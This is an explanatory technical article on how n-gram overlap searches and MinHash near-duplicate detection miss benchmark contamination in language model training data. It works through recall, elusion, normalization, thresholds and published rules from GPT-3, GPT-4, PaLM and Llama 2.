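# Estimating how much benchmark contamination overlap searches miss

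## What an overlap search counts, and where contamination can slip past it

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that developers use to test and compare language models. Each question, with its answer if it has one, is a benchmark item. The training corpus is the text a model learns from: web pages, books, code and, increasingly, text written by other models. Contamination is the presence in that corpus of a benchmark item or text equivalent to it under some stated definition. A model trained on the questions can do well by remembering them, so its score is a poor guide to how it will handle new ones.

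Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, list three ways a benchmark can leak into training data without bad intent. Its makers may post it on a public site, where web scrapers collect it. They may have built it from text that was already public, such as Wikipedia. Or a developer may store the questions that testers send to one model and train the next model on them. The paper also describes an early warning sign, which was that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten Codeforces programming problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones.

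The usual check is an overlap search for strings that the benchmark and the corpus share. Most overlap searches use n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens (the word fragments a model processes). A program first normalizes both texts, for instance by lowercasing them and removing punctuation, so that trivial differences do not hide a match. It then indexes the benchmark's n-grams and searches the corpus for them. Many versions also score how much of a benchmark item a document reproduces, and flag the document if the score passes a threshold.

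Developers run this search before training to clean the data, and after training to decide which scores to trust. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, looked for shared 8-grams before training and removed documents that scored 0.85 or higher. *From Zero to Hero* (2026), a paper on Armenian language models, used the search after a model had answered all 50 questions of a science test correctly. It found no 8-gram in common between the questions and the Armenian side of its science and mathematics data, and concluded that the score reflected capability. That may well be right, since the model had scored 86% before training on that data. But the search would also have found no match if the data had contained a reworded Armenian question or an English original.

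### What counts as contaminated

A search's miss rate is the share of contamination it fails to find, so it can't be interpreted until "contaminated" is defined. Cheng, Chang and Wu (2025), in *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models*, found no definition that the field shares. An invented test item shows why the definition matters: "A tank holds 240 litres. A pump removes 15 litres a minute. How many minutes until the tank is empty?" Five training texts might count as contamination, depending on how broad the definition is.

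| Relation to the item | Training text | Longest shared run, in words |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copy | The item itself | 20 |
| Near-duplicate | A tank holds 240 L. A pump removes 15 L per minute. How many minutes until the tank is empty? | 9 |
| Paraphrase | How long does it take to drain a 240-litre tank at 15 litres per minute? | 2 |
| Translation | Ein Tank fasst 240 Liter. Eine Pumpe entfernt 15 Liter pro Minute. Nach wie vielen Minuten ist der Tank leer? | 1 |
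| Problem with the same solution | A press must print 240 posters and prints 15 a minute. How many minutes will the job take? | 5 |

A search for shared 8-grams finds only the first two texts. It misses nothing if only verbatim copies and near-duplicates count as contamination, but it misses three texts if all five count. The values in the last column also don't fall steadily, because the poster problem shares a longer run with the item than the paraphrase does, even though the paraphrase is the same question reworded.

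Liu (2025), in *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?*, sets out an n-gram definition, under which a text belongs to the training set if it shares at least one n-gram with any training document. Under this definition, an exhaustive search for n-grams of that length has a miss rate of zero by construction. Liu presents this as a pitfall and argues that the definition should match the consequences people care about. For a benchmark, the consequence is an inflated score, which points to a definition based on content. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, use such a definition, calling a training text a semantic duplicate of a benchmark item if learning to solve the text is enough to solve the item. They ran published cleaning methods on pairs of this kind from the training data of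 Olmo 3, an open model, and the best single method removed 6.5% of them.

People who agree that contamination should be judged by content still disagree about what counts. Suppose the tank problem is changed to have 360 litres and a pump that removes 12 a minute. Xin (2026), in *What Should We Remove?*, had reviewers label pairs of training and benchmark problems, and treated a changed instance like this one as a false alarm. NVIDIA's instructions to its checking model, printed in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), class a problem that differs only in surface details or numbers as "method leakage", which is contamination, though NVIDIA removes it only if the checking model also rates it severe. An 8-gram search would flag the changed problem under either definition, because eleven words in a row are still the same. *DCR* (2025) uses a much broader definition. Its example of semantic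 contamination pairs a benchmark sentence naming Donald Trump as the 47th president with a training sentence reporting that Kamala Harris lost the 2024 election. To measure a miss rate, an auditor has to choose one definition and keep to it.

The definition must also specify which parts of an item count, because a corpus may contain the question without its answer. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) therefore grades its matches by which fields appear in the corpus, starting with the question alone.

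### Pairs, documents and items

An overlap search can count matched pairs, training documents, or benchmark items. A matched pair is one training document and one benchmark item that it duplicates. The other two counts include each document or item once, however many matches it has. The choice of count can greatly change how contaminated the same data appears, as NVIDIA's figures in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* show. The checking model classified about 3% of the candidate pairs it saw as severe contamination. On that basis, NVIDIA removed 20,671 training samples, about 0.09% of the post-training data. Those samples matched 1,808 benchmark questions, or 6.0% of all the questions checked.

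Even the document count depends on how repeats are counted. Xin counts a problem once for each corpus it appears in, so 1,197,691 distinct texts become 1,673,514 training items.

A popular item can match many documents. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes an Arabic-centred model, reports finding one piece of text from its benchmarks in 11,485 separate documents. The matches came from Quranic verses, hadith and stock instructions, which are common throughout Arabic text, and the developers set them aside on review as false alarms. Real duplicates also accumulate, which changes what a given level of detection achieves.

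Suppose an item has k duplicates in the corpus, and the search finds each one independently with probability r. The search flags the item if it finds at least one duplicate, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − r)^k. It removes all the duplicates only if it finds all k, which happens with probability r^k. If k = 10 and r = 0.065, the best removal rate that Spiesberger and colleagues measured, the chance of flagging the item is 1 − 0.935^10, or about 49%. The chance of removing all ten duplicates is 0.065^10, or about one in a trillion. On average, more than nine of the ten stay in the corpus.

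So the same search misses 93.5% of pairs and 51% of items, and it almost never finds every pair for an item. Which figure matters depends on the use. One hit per item is enough to drop suspect items from a finished model's score, but keeping an item out of the training data requires finding all of its pairs.

Assuming that duplicates are caught independently overstates the chance of a flag, because a search that misses one translation of a question tends to miss the others for the same reason. If the search always caught or missed all ten duplicates together, it would flag the item with probability 6.5% and clean it with the same probability. Real corpora presumably lie somewhere between independence and this extreme. r also varies by benchmark. On MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, no single method removed more than 0.27% of the pairs, so ten independent duplicates would give at most a 2.7%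 chance of a flag.

### Recall, miss rate and elusion rate

Recall is the share of contaminated items that a check finds. The miss rate, also called the false-negative rate, is one minus recall. Lawyers who search large collections of emails for evidence also measure elusion, which *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) defines as the proportion of unreviewed documents that are relevant. For a benchmark, elusion is the share of unflagged items that are contaminated.

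An overlap search's elusion rate and miss rate can differ widely. Suppose a search flags 60 items in a benchmark of 1,000, and a careful reader confirms that all 60 are contaminated. Suppose also that 47 of the 940 unflagged items are contaminated, a figure that an auditor would in practice have to estimate, for example by checking a sample. The elusion rate is 47 out of 940, or 5%, so 95% of the unflagged items are clean. But the search missed 47 of the benchmark's 107 contaminated items (60 + 47), which gives it a miss rate of 44% and a recall of 56%.

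The two rates have different denominators. If F flagged items are confirmed, U items are unflagged and the elusion rate is e, the search missed eU items and its miss rate is eU / (F + eU). An elusion rate of 5% is therefore compatible with almost any miss rate. If the search correctly flagged 600 items, 5% of the remaining 400 would be 20 items, and the miss rate would be 3%. If it correctly flagged only 6, 5% of the remaining 994 would be about 50 items, and the miss rate would be 89%. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) gives the extreme case, in which 1% of a collection is relevant and a review that finds nothing still has an elusion rate of only 1%.

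A low elusion rate is even more misleading when it is counted in documents, because contaminated documents are such a small part of any corpus. In a corpus of a billion documents, an elusion rate of one in a million leaves a thousand contaminated documents undetected, enough to cover every item of the invented benchmark once.

All 60 flags were correct, which shows that the search has high precision, the share of flagged cases that are truly contaminated. Precision doesn't measure how many contaminated cases the search missed. Grossman and Cormack cite a 1985 experiment by David Blair and M. E. Maron, in which lawyers and paralegals searched a collection until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents. They had found 20%, even though 79% of the documents they retrieved were relevant. Xin reports the same pattern for benchmark contamination in mathematics data. Exact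 matching produced no observed false positives but found only about 7% of the duplicates that reviewers confirmed in the corpora held back for testing.

### The stages at which a copy gets lost

A search has several steps, and a copy that drops out at one of them never reaches the next.

Some copies are in data that nobody searched. Spiesberger and colleagues could search all of Olmo 3's post-training data but only 1% of its pretraining data. A search can also leave out benchmarks. For *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a model that screens prompts for attacks, the developers filtered the training data against four internal test sets, so the filter could not catch copies of anything else.

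Preprocessing also affects which copies a search misses. Arabic writers spell the same word with different forms of certain letters, so *Jais 3* converted these variants to one form in the training and benchmark texts before matching. Without that step, a copy in another spelling would not match. NVIDIA's pipeline cuts each training sample down to its problem statement, so it misses contamination in the answers.

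The search then has to retrieve the copy. A translation shares too few words with the item for an n-gram index to retrieve it. Sampling the text can also cause misses. The *Jais 3* search tests an 8-gram at every third token, so it can miss a shared run of exactly eight tokens that starts between two tested positions. A retrieved copy may still score under the threshold, for example because it contains only half of the question.

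Finally, some pipelines pass the surviving pairs to an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether the training text duplicates the item. Judges also make mistakes. Spiesberger and colleagues' judge recognized at least 96% of the pairs that human annotators had labelled exact or equivalent, but it missed 30.4% of the Codeforces pairs in which the annotators saw one problem as a subset of the other.

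Outsiders can find it hard to tell which stage failed. The *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* developers filtered against sets including Aegis-2.0, a collection of safety prompts. When they measured again after training, 21.3% of its test prompts still overlapped with the training data, and 176 were verbatim matches. Some of the filters dropped only rows with more than 50% overlap, which could let a verbatim prompt through inside a much longer row, but a step that skipped the check would have produced the same result.

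Overall recall is the product of the stages' recalls, where each stage's recall is the share it keeps of the copies that survived the stage before. Small losses at each stage can therefore combine into a large one. Grossman and Cormack work through a legal review in which three stages with 70% recall each give an overall recall of 34% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). In the invented benchmark, if every contaminated item has a single copy in the corpus, five stages that each keep 89% of the copies that reach them reduce recall to 56%.

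The condition about surviving copies is easy to overlook when a developer quotes the recall of one stage. Xin found that a cleaning rule backed by an LLM judge caught 98.2% of the confirmed duplicates in the test corpora. Xin calls this figure "candidate-frame recall" because it covers only pairs that the earlier stages had retrieved. If those stages had retrieved half of all the duplicates in the data, the recall of the whole search would be about 49%.

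## How normalization, match length and thresholds decide what is found

Developers have made different choices at every step of an overlap search, from normalization to the final threshold, so one published rule can catch a copy that another misses.

### Four published rules

In an early overlap search, for GPT-2 in 2019, OpenAI calculated what percentage of a test set's 8-grams also occurred in the training text, according to *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024).

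*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes two rules OpenAI used for GPT-3. Before training, OpenAI searched the training documents for any run of 13 words that also appeared in a test item, and removed the run along with a 200-character window around it. After training, it checked each benchmark with its own match length N, set to the 5th percentile of the benchmark's item lengths in words, with a minimum of 8 for ordinary tasks and a maximum of 13. It labeled an item "dirty" if the item shared even one run of N words with the training data.

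Google used a stricter test for PaLM, counting an item as contaminated if more than 70% of its 8-grams occurred in the training data (Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*).

OpenAI changed its method for GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company removed all spaces and symbols from the benchmark items and the training data, then drew three random 50-character substrings from each item. It counted an item as contaminated if any of the three occurred in a training example. For items under 50 characters, it searched for the whole item.

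In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta required a match to be longer than ten tokens and allowed up to four mismatches, none of them in the first ten tokens. It scored each item by the share of its tokens inside such matches, with cut-offs at 20% and 80%.

The near-duplicate of the tank problem shows how much these rules differ. It replaces "litres" with "L" twice and "a" with "per" once, which changes 3 of the item's 20 words.

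| Rule | An item counts as contaminated when | Result for the near-duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | it shares one run of N words, with N from 8 to 13 | Caught if N is 8 or 9, otherwise missed |
| PaLM | over 70% of its 8-grams occur in the corpus | Missed, since 2 of its 13 8-grams occur (15%) |
| GPT-4 | one of three random 50-character substrings occurs | Missed, since the longest shared run has 39 characters |
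| Llama 2 | matches of over ten tokens cover 20% (or 80%) of it | Depends on the tokenizer; at best over 20%, but not 80% |

### Differences that survive normalization

Normalization only helps with the differences its designers thought of. GPT-3's normalization lowercased the text and dropped punctuation. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2026) searched four corpora for shared 13-grams but kept upper and lower case distinct, so its search would miss a copy that a website had put in capitals.

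They also applied NFKC, a Unicode standard that replaces many variant characters with plain ones. It turns the single-character "fi" often found in text extracted from PDFs into two letters, and a superscript 2 into an ordinary 2, but it leaves curly apostrophes as they are. If the next step strips only straight apostrophes, "don't" becomes "dont" in one text and stays unchanged in the other, and no n-gram containing the word will match.

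The two texts also need the same word boundaries to match. If a program deletes hyphens and splits at spaces, "240-litre tank" becomes two words and "240 litre tank" becomes three. Splitting at spaces also turns a whole Chinese sentence into one word. Searching in a model's own tokens can miss matches too, because many tokenizers encode a word differently at the start of a line than after a space. Kim and colleagues cite such artefacts as a reason to measure text in whole words.

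Mathematics and code are harder still to match. After a program strips the symbols, "x^2 + 3x - 4 = 0" becomes four words and "x^2+3x-4=0" becomes one. Another site may have the same equation in LaTeX, the typesetting language of most mathematical papers, whose commands leave extra letters after stripping. In code, renaming a variable changes the text everywhere the variable occurs, and an automatic formatter can change the spacing on every line. GPT-4's rule avoids the spacing problem by deleting all spaces and symbols, but it then treats "x + 5" and "x - 5" as the same. It is hard to find published measurements of how many copies searches miss because of formatting alone.

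Some searches also delete stop words, very common words such as "the" and "is". *MixtureVitae* (2025), which describes an open training dataset, does this for English, and *Latxa* (2024), which describes a Basque language model, also drops auxiliary verbs. The search can then still match a copy in which someone has changed "the" to "a". But each n-gram spans more of the original text, and the benchmark items get shorter. Without "a", "how", "until", "the" and "is", the tank problem has 13 words left, which make exactly one 13-gram. The *MixtureVitae* rule flags a document only if it contains at least three different 13-grams from a benchmark, so it couldn't flag a page whose only benchmark text was a verbatim copy of this item.

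### Short items and split documents

An item with fewer than n words has no n-gram to match, so an n-gram search gives no evidence that it is clean. For this reason, *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) calls an 8-gram threshold impractical for texts with fewer than eight words. In one of the Basque benchmarks that *Latxa* covers, the median question has four words. Latxa's developers therefore reported overlap at several match lengths, but warned that runs of one to five words often match by chance. GPT-3's developers left most items under eight words out of their filtering.

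A search can miss long items if the corpus stores documents in pieces. *Critical Confabulation* (2025) describes a sentence-by-sentence search of the training data of OLMo 2, an open model, designed to find matches even where the corpus had split a page or paragraph. The researchers also logged how many lines their program failed to read, because unread data would otherwise pass for clean data, and found few. GPT-3's developers discovered a similar gap only after training. A bug had stopped their filter from working on long documents such as books, and retraining the model would have cost too much.

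### What developers leave out of the index

Indexing causes few missed matches unless developers deliberately discard some n-grams. Some developers index the benchmark and check each training document against it, as was done for *K2-Horizon*, while others index the corpus and look up strings from the benchmark. Many store hashes, which are short numerical codes, instead of the n-grams themselves. Hashing can create false matches but can't hide true ones.

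GPT-3's filter ignored any 13-gram that matched more than ten training documents. The developers had inspected examples and found mostly common cultural phrases and legal boilerplate, which they wanted the model to learn. But if eleven training documents reproduce a popular benchmark question, the filter also ignores every 13-gram in that question. A frequency limit can thus hide the items that a model has had the most chances to memorize. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives common n-grams less weight in the score instead of dropping them.

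Many benchmarks come with a training split, a set of similar questions that developers may train on. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-4 on part of the training splits of two mathematics benchmarks. To avoid flagging such legitimate text, *MixtureVitae* removes every 13-gram that also occurs in the training split from its index of test-split 13-grams. If a test question repeats the wording of a training question and differs only in a number near the end, the index loses most of that question's 13-grams. If the test question duplicates a training question, the index loses all of them, and the search cannot find any copy of the question.

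### Scores and what they divide by

Most overlap scores are fractions, and the denominator matters as much as the threshold. PaLM and Llama 2 divided the amount of overlap by the length of the benchmark item, so the length of the training document did not affect the score. Other rules divide by the length of the training document.

*Infini-gram* (2024), which describes a language model built from n-gram counts, dropped a training document only if at least 80% of the document's 13-grams occurred in the test data. A page containing only a 40-word question has 28 13-grams, all of which match. If the page also has eight words of other text, such as a title and a menu, the share falls to 28 out of 36, or 78%, and the page stays in the training data. The rule makes more sense for the paper's own test data, which often consisted of long texts from the Pile, a collection of web pages, books and other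 documents. It would miss almost any copy of a short question that has other text around it.

*MixtureVitae* also divides by document length, but its threshold is only 0.1%. An item with 40 words left after stop-word removal has at most 28 matching 13-grams, so a verbatim copy falls below the threshold only in a document with more than 28,000 different 13-grams, which would be the length of a book.

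The order of scoring can also affect what a search finds. The *Olmo 3* search scores the answer and any accompanying passage only if the question matches well enough. It therefore misses a document that rewords the question but keeps the original passage and answer. It also requires stronger matches for short texts, so a few edits are more likely to make it miss a short item than a long one.

### How many edits a match survives

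A simple model shows the effect of match length. Suppose an item has L words, and a copy changes each word independently with probability p. Each word then survives with probability s = 1 − p. A search for n-grams misses the copy if no n consecutive words survive, which happens with probability q(L).

If L is less than n, there is no room for a run of n words, so q(L) = 1. If L equals n, the search misses unless every word survives, so q(n) = 1 − s^n. For longer items, start with the first L − 1 words. The search misses all L words if it misses the first L − 1 and the last word doesn't complete the first surviving run. For the last word to complete that run, three things must happen: the last n words all survive (probability s^n), the word just before them has changed (probability p), and the L − n − 1 words before that contain no surviving run (probability q(L − n − 1)). Therefore

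q(L) = q(L − 1) − p · s^n · q(L − n − 1).

The table gives the probability of a miss for items of 20 words, the length of the tank problem, and 40 words.

| Words changed | 13-grams, 20 words | 13-grams, 40 words | 8-grams, 20 words | 8-grams, 40 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 21% | 14% | 1% |
| 20% | 87% | 67% | 46% | 16% |

A reader would at once recognize a copy with one word in five changed, but a 13-gram search misses two thirds of such copies when they are 40 words long and would miss about 30% at 100 words.

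These figures assume that one shared run is enough to flag an item. A rule like PaLM's, which requires 70% of an item's 8-grams to match, misses edited copies much more easily. An 8-gram survives with probability s^8, so at p = 0.1 only 43% of an item's 8-grams survive on average. The average stays above 70% only if fewer than about one word in 23 changes.

GPT-4's check can also miss an item because it searches for only three randomly chosen 50-character substrings. If a fraction f of the item's possible 50-character substrings survives verbatim, all three searches miss with probability of about (1 − f)^3. That is 12.5% if half survive and 51% if a fifth survive. For short items, f is smaller than the share of the text that survives. If half of a 200-character item survives as one block, 51 of its 151 possible substrings are intact, and the chance of a miss is 29%. *Infini-gram mini* (2025),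 which presents a tool for searching very large corpora, avoids this sampling loss by looking up a 50-character substring starting at every word. However, an item is classed as suspicious only if at least 20% of those substrings match.

Real edits aren't independent, so assuming they are can make the estimated miss rate too high or too low, depending on where the edits fall. Suppose someone rewrites eight consecutive words of a 40-word item. The other 32 words form at most two blocks, one of which has at least 16 words, so a 13-gram search always finds the copy. If the eight changes were independent and scattered, the search would miss about two thirds of such copies. But changing just the 13th, 26th and 39th words leaves no unchanged run longer than 12 words, so the search always misses the copy. Mathematical text can come close to this. If every fifth word is a formula and a website renders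 formulas differently, no matching run is longer than four words, though four fifths of the words are unchanged.

Copies also differ in how heavily people have edited them. Suppose half the copies of 40-word items are verbatim and the other half have 20% of their words changed. On average, 10% of the words are changed, for which the table gives a miss rate of 21%. But the search misses none of the verbatim copies and 67% of the edited ones, so the actual miss rate is about 33%.

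Running the same search again doesn't reveal these misses. Kim and colleagues removed every document in one corpus that shared a 13-gram with their benchmarks, then selected data from the rest. They rescanned samples of that data and found no matches, which confirms that the removal worked. They conclude that a model trained on such data can't have memorized the items it is scored on, but a copy with a change every dozen words would have passed both scans.

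### Judging the rules by their effect on scores

Comparing rules on real data is difficult because nobody has a full list of the contaminated items. Singh and colleagues used benchmark scores as a substitute. They judged each rule by the estimated performance gain, which is a model's score on the whole benchmark minus its score on the items the rule does not flag. If the flagged items gave the model an advantage, leaving them out should lower its score.

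They compared four ways of scoring an item:

- The n-gram score, based on PaLM's rule, is the share of the item's n-grams that occur in the corpus.
- The token score, which they trace to GPT-3, is the share of the item's tokens that lie inside any matching n-gram.
- The extended score, based on Llama 2's rule, also counts tokens but lets a match continue past a few mismatches.
- The longest-match score, which is new, counts only the tokens in the single longest match.

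The researchers applied these scores to 13 benchmarks and seven models: four sizes of Llama 1 and three of Pythia, an older open family trained on the Pile. They tried match lengths of 8, 10, 13 and 20 tokens, allowed up to five mismatches in the two scores that tolerate them, and varied the minimum number of times an n-gram had to occur in the corpus to count, from 1 to 100. For each model and benchmark, they picked the threshold that gave the largest gain relative to its standard error.

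The longest-match score detected a statistically significant gain in 54 of the 91 combinations of model and benchmark, while the other three scores each detected one in 33 to 37. Only the longest-match score detected significant gains on the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH, or on MBPP, the set of Python tasks. A likely reason is that the other scores add up fragments from unrelated documents, so an item made of common phrases can look heavily contaminated.

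Match lengths above 8 tokens caused false negatives on nearly every benchmark because they left out items that did raise scores. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, 67.9% of items had at least one match at 8 tokens but only 33.8% did at 10, and the estimated gain for the largest Llama model also shrank. Requiring an n-gram to occur more than once in the corpus had a similar effect. Since 8 was the smallest value tested, the best length could be shorter. Eight tokens is a looser requirement than the eight words in GPT-3's rule, because many words take more than one token.

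The best thresholds were also low, between 0.04 and 0.40, whereas PaLM's was 0.7 and Llama 2's upper cut-off was 0.8. With the best settings, the estimated gain from contamination for the largest Llama model was 18 points on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, and 25 on Big Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Singh and colleagues think overly strict rules may explain why earlier developers saw so little effect.

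Allowing mismatches left the ranking of items from most to least contaminated nearly unchanged. Singh and colleagues suspect this is because their method tolerates only substitutions, so one inserted or deleted word still ends a match. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026), which presents a tool for approximate matching, also reports a modest benefit. Exact matching of ten-token strings flagged 338 of 2,564 benchmark items, and accepting similar strings added 36.

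The measure is poorly suited to estimating a miss rate because it registers only the misses that change scores. On GSM8K, MATH and MBPP, the most lenient settings flagged up to about 90% of items for the Pythia models, with no significant gain in scores. Singh and colleagues' method treats those flags as false positives, but they acknowledge that the models may have been too weak to benefit from real copies.

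Misses also distort the estimated gain used to judge search rules. In the invented benchmark, the search flags 60 of the 107 contaminated items. Suppose a model gets 90% of contaminated items right and 60% of the others. It scores 63.2% overall, so contamination has added 3.2 points. But the 940 unflagged items include 47 contaminated ones, and the model scores 61.5% on that group, so the estimated gain is only 1.7 points, about half the true figure. A better rule that found the other 47 would raise the estimate to 3.2, but the standard error is about 1.6 points, so even this improvement would be hard to tell from noise. If the model had learned nothing from those 47 items, finding them wouldn't change the estimate. Since all four scores look for shared strings, a paraphrase that they all miss stays in every "clean" group and makes every rule look less useful than it is.

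A matching rule that happens to flag easy items will also show a gain, even without copying. Singh and colleagues think such a rule is unlikely to do well across many benchmarks. That seems right, but something similar may happen on PIQA. Models answer PIQA by assigning a probability to each possible answer, so a familiar phrase in the correct answer could help even if the question never appeared in training. Some of the extra items that 8-token matching found in PIQA may be of this kind. They count as misses if contamination means any unearned advantage, but not if the corpus must contain the item or an equivalent.

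### What looser matching costs

Shorter n-grams and lower thresholds find more copies, but they also flag more text unrelated to the benchmark. Singh and colleagues give the example of "a mosaic with chips of", a phrase from a mathematics problem that appears in the corpus but is not evidence of contamination. Benchmarks generated from templates are especially prone to such false matches, because a phrase such as "is to the left of the red ball" recurs across many items.

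Multiple-choice questions often share their wording too. "Which of the following statements best describes the main idea of the passage?" has exactly 13 words, so a 13-gram search would match any two reading tests that use it. The answer options would distinguish the two questions, but GPT-4's search sometimes left them out, and OpenAI warned that this could increase false positives. *MixtureVitae* tries to filter out exam instructions and other boilerplate before building its index. This helps, but it leaves few n-grams to match in items that consist mostly of such wording.

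Source passages cause false positives on a larger scale. For DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, GPT-3's rule flagged 94% of items. The developers confirmed that every matching training document contained the source passage but not the questions or answers. Kim and colleagues likewise attribute the matches in their three most affected benchmarks to passages rather than leaked answers. Standard snippets cause a similar problem in code. In *MixtureVitae*, 341,554 documents matched HumanEval, which has only 164 problems, and the developers attribute this to common code rather than leaked tests. That is plausible for most of the matches, but the count alone doesn't show how many are real copies.

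False positives waste effort and can also leave an unrepresentative set of unflagged examples. The search flagged 94% of DROP, and GPT-3's developers suspected that the model scored lower on the remaining 6% because those examples were unusual. In training data, a loose filter throws away useful text. OpenAI at first removed whole documents after a single match, then stopped because this removed too many long documents, such as books.

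Suppose a looser rule flags 160 items in the invented benchmark instead of 60, and 80 of the 160 are truly contaminated. Recall rises from 56% to 75% (80 out of 107), while precision falls from 100% to 50%. Whether the looser rule is better depends on how the flags are used. A reviewer would find 20 more contaminated items but also have to check 80 clean ones, whereas a program that deletes every match would remove those 80 clean items from the benchmark.

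Some developers therefore search loosely first and apply a stricter test to the results. *MeditronFO* (2026), which describes training data for medical models, flags any training sample that shares an 8-gram with a benchmark question. It then aligns the two texts token by token and removes the sample only if they differ by no more than half. The second test rules out chance matches on stock phrases, but it also misses real copies that the first search found if the question has changed too much.

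## Near-duplicate detection and its blind spots

Near-duplicate detection measures how much two texts resemble each other overall, so a copy with a few scattered edits scores lower but may still be detected. Developers use it mostly to remove repeated documents from a training corpus (deduplication), but some also use it to search for benchmark items. *LSHBloom* (Khan, Underwood and colleagues, 2024) describes MinHash with locality-sensitive hashing as by far the most popular way to deduplicate text for language models.

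### From shingles to candidate pairs

The program first cuts each text into overlapping n-grams, called shingles, and treats the text as a set of shingles. The Jaccard similarity of two texts is the number of shingles they share divided by the number that occur in at least one of them. The tank problem and its near-duplicate each have 16 five-word shingles and share 5, so their similarity is 5/27, or 0.19. With three-word shingles, they share 11 of 25 distinct shingles and the similarity is 0.44, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing the shingle length.

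A billion documents form about 5 × 10^17 pairs, far too many to compare. MinHash, which Andrei Broder introduced in 1997, replaces each document with a short signature:

1. A hash function assigns every shingle a number that is effectively random.
2. The program keeps only the smallest number in each document.
3. It repeats this with k different hash functions, which gives each document a signature of k numbers.

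Two documents have the same lowest number if the lowest-numbered shingle in their combined set belongs to both. Every shingle in that set is equally likely to be the lowest, so the chance that the two documents' lowest numbers match equals the Jaccard similarity J. With k hashes, the share of matching numbers in two signatures estimates J with a standard error of √(J(1 − J)/k). For the 64 hashes used in *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), a dataset of Somali web pages, the error is about 0.06 at J = 0.5.

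Locality-sensitive hashing then avoids comparing every pair of signatures. It splits each signature into b bands of r hashes, and two documents become a candidate pair if they agree on every hash in at least one band. *Towards EnergyGPT* (2025), which describes a language model for the energy sector, derives the probability of this for a pair with similarity s. All r hashes in a band match with probability s^r, so a band fails with probability 1 − s^r, and all b bands fail with probability (1 − s^r)^b. The pair becomes a candidate with probability

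1 − (1 − s^r)^b.

With 20 bands of 5 hashes, the probability is about 5% at s = 0.3, 47% at 0.5 and 99.96% at 0.8.

### A known curve and an unknown distribution

Published settings differ widely. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) used 450 bands of 20 hashes to clean four English datasets. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) used 8 bands of 8 on a corpus of Polish texts from 1800 to 1918. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) used 14 bands of 8 for its multilingual datasets, and *Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025) used 20 bands of 13 for its mathematics dataset. *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues, 2022) used 15 bands of 2 on a collection of ten million old newspaper articles. The table applies the formula to each setting.

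| Setting | Bands × hashes | s = 0.3 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silcock and colleagues | 15 × 2 | 76% | 99% | over 99.99% |
| *SomaliWeb v1* | 16 × 4 | 12% | 64% | 99.98% |
| *Mix, MinHash, and Match* | 14 × 8 | 0.1% | 5% | 92% |
| Kocur | 8 × 8 | 0.05% | 3% | 77% |
| *Nemotron-CC-Math* | 20 × 13 | under 0.01% | 0.2% | 68% |
| Lee and colleagues | 450 × 20 | under 0.01% | 0.04% | 99.5% |

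(*SomaliWeb v1* reports slightly lower values, 63.2% and 98.4%, but its formula gives the values above.) The shingles also differ, from three words to 24 characters, so the same pair of documents would have a different s in each row. *Nemotron-CC-Math* names 0.8 as its target similarity, but its setting misses about a third of pairs at that similarity.

Many pipelines then check the candidates, which can only lower recall. Lee and colleagues required both a true Jaccard similarity and an edit similarity above 0.8. Edit similarity is one minus the ratio of insertions, deletions and substitutions to the length of the longer text. The near-duplicate of the tank problem has an edit similarity of 0.85, counted in words, but it would fail the Jaccard test at 0.19. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* instead checks the similarity estimated from the signatures. A pair whose true similarity is 0.8 will get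 an estimate below 0.8 roughly half the time.

The formula gives the exact miss rate for copies of a known similarity, but an auditor doesn't know how similar the real copies are. With 20 bands of 5, the search proposes nearly all the copies if every one has similarity 0.8. If half of them have similarity 0.3 instead, it misses 48% of all copies.

The pairs that a search finds are a poor guide to how similarity is distributed among all pairs. Lee and colleagues plotted the similarities of the pairs their hashing had proposed, saw few near the threshold, and concluded that they had probably caught most near-duplicates above it. The formula for the probability of finding a pair supports that conclusion for pairs above 0.8. But with their settings, the hashing proposes only 1.6% of pairs with similarity 0.6, so the plot would look nearly empty there even if such copies were common. In principle,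 an auditor could correct for this by dividing the number of pairs found at each similarity by the probability of finding them. At 0.5, though, each pair found would stand for about 2,300 pairs, so the estimate would depend on a few chance finds.

### A question inside a longer page

Jaccard similarity compares whole documents, so it is low whenever one text is much longer than the other, even if the longer text contains all of the shorter one (the containment problem). Suppose a 2,000-word page quotes a 60-word question verbatim. With five-word shingles, the question has 56 and the page has 1,996, so the similarity is 56/1,996, or about 0.03. The chance that hashing with 20 bands of 5 hashes selects this pair as a candidate is about one in three million.

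A containment score avoids this problem by dividing the number of shared shingles by the number in the shorter text, which gives 1 in this example. After removing near-duplicates with a Jaccard threshold of 0.8, Kocur set aside 2,944 documents for testing and calculated the share of each one's five-word shingles that occurred anywhere in the training text. The share was at least 90% for 51 documents. These included newspaper issues duplicated under neighbouring library identifiers, with Jaccard similarities of about 0.75, and books scanned by two libraries. Kocur moved every document whose share was at least 50% to the training side and repeated the measurement until none remained. This removed 180 documents, or 6% of the sample.

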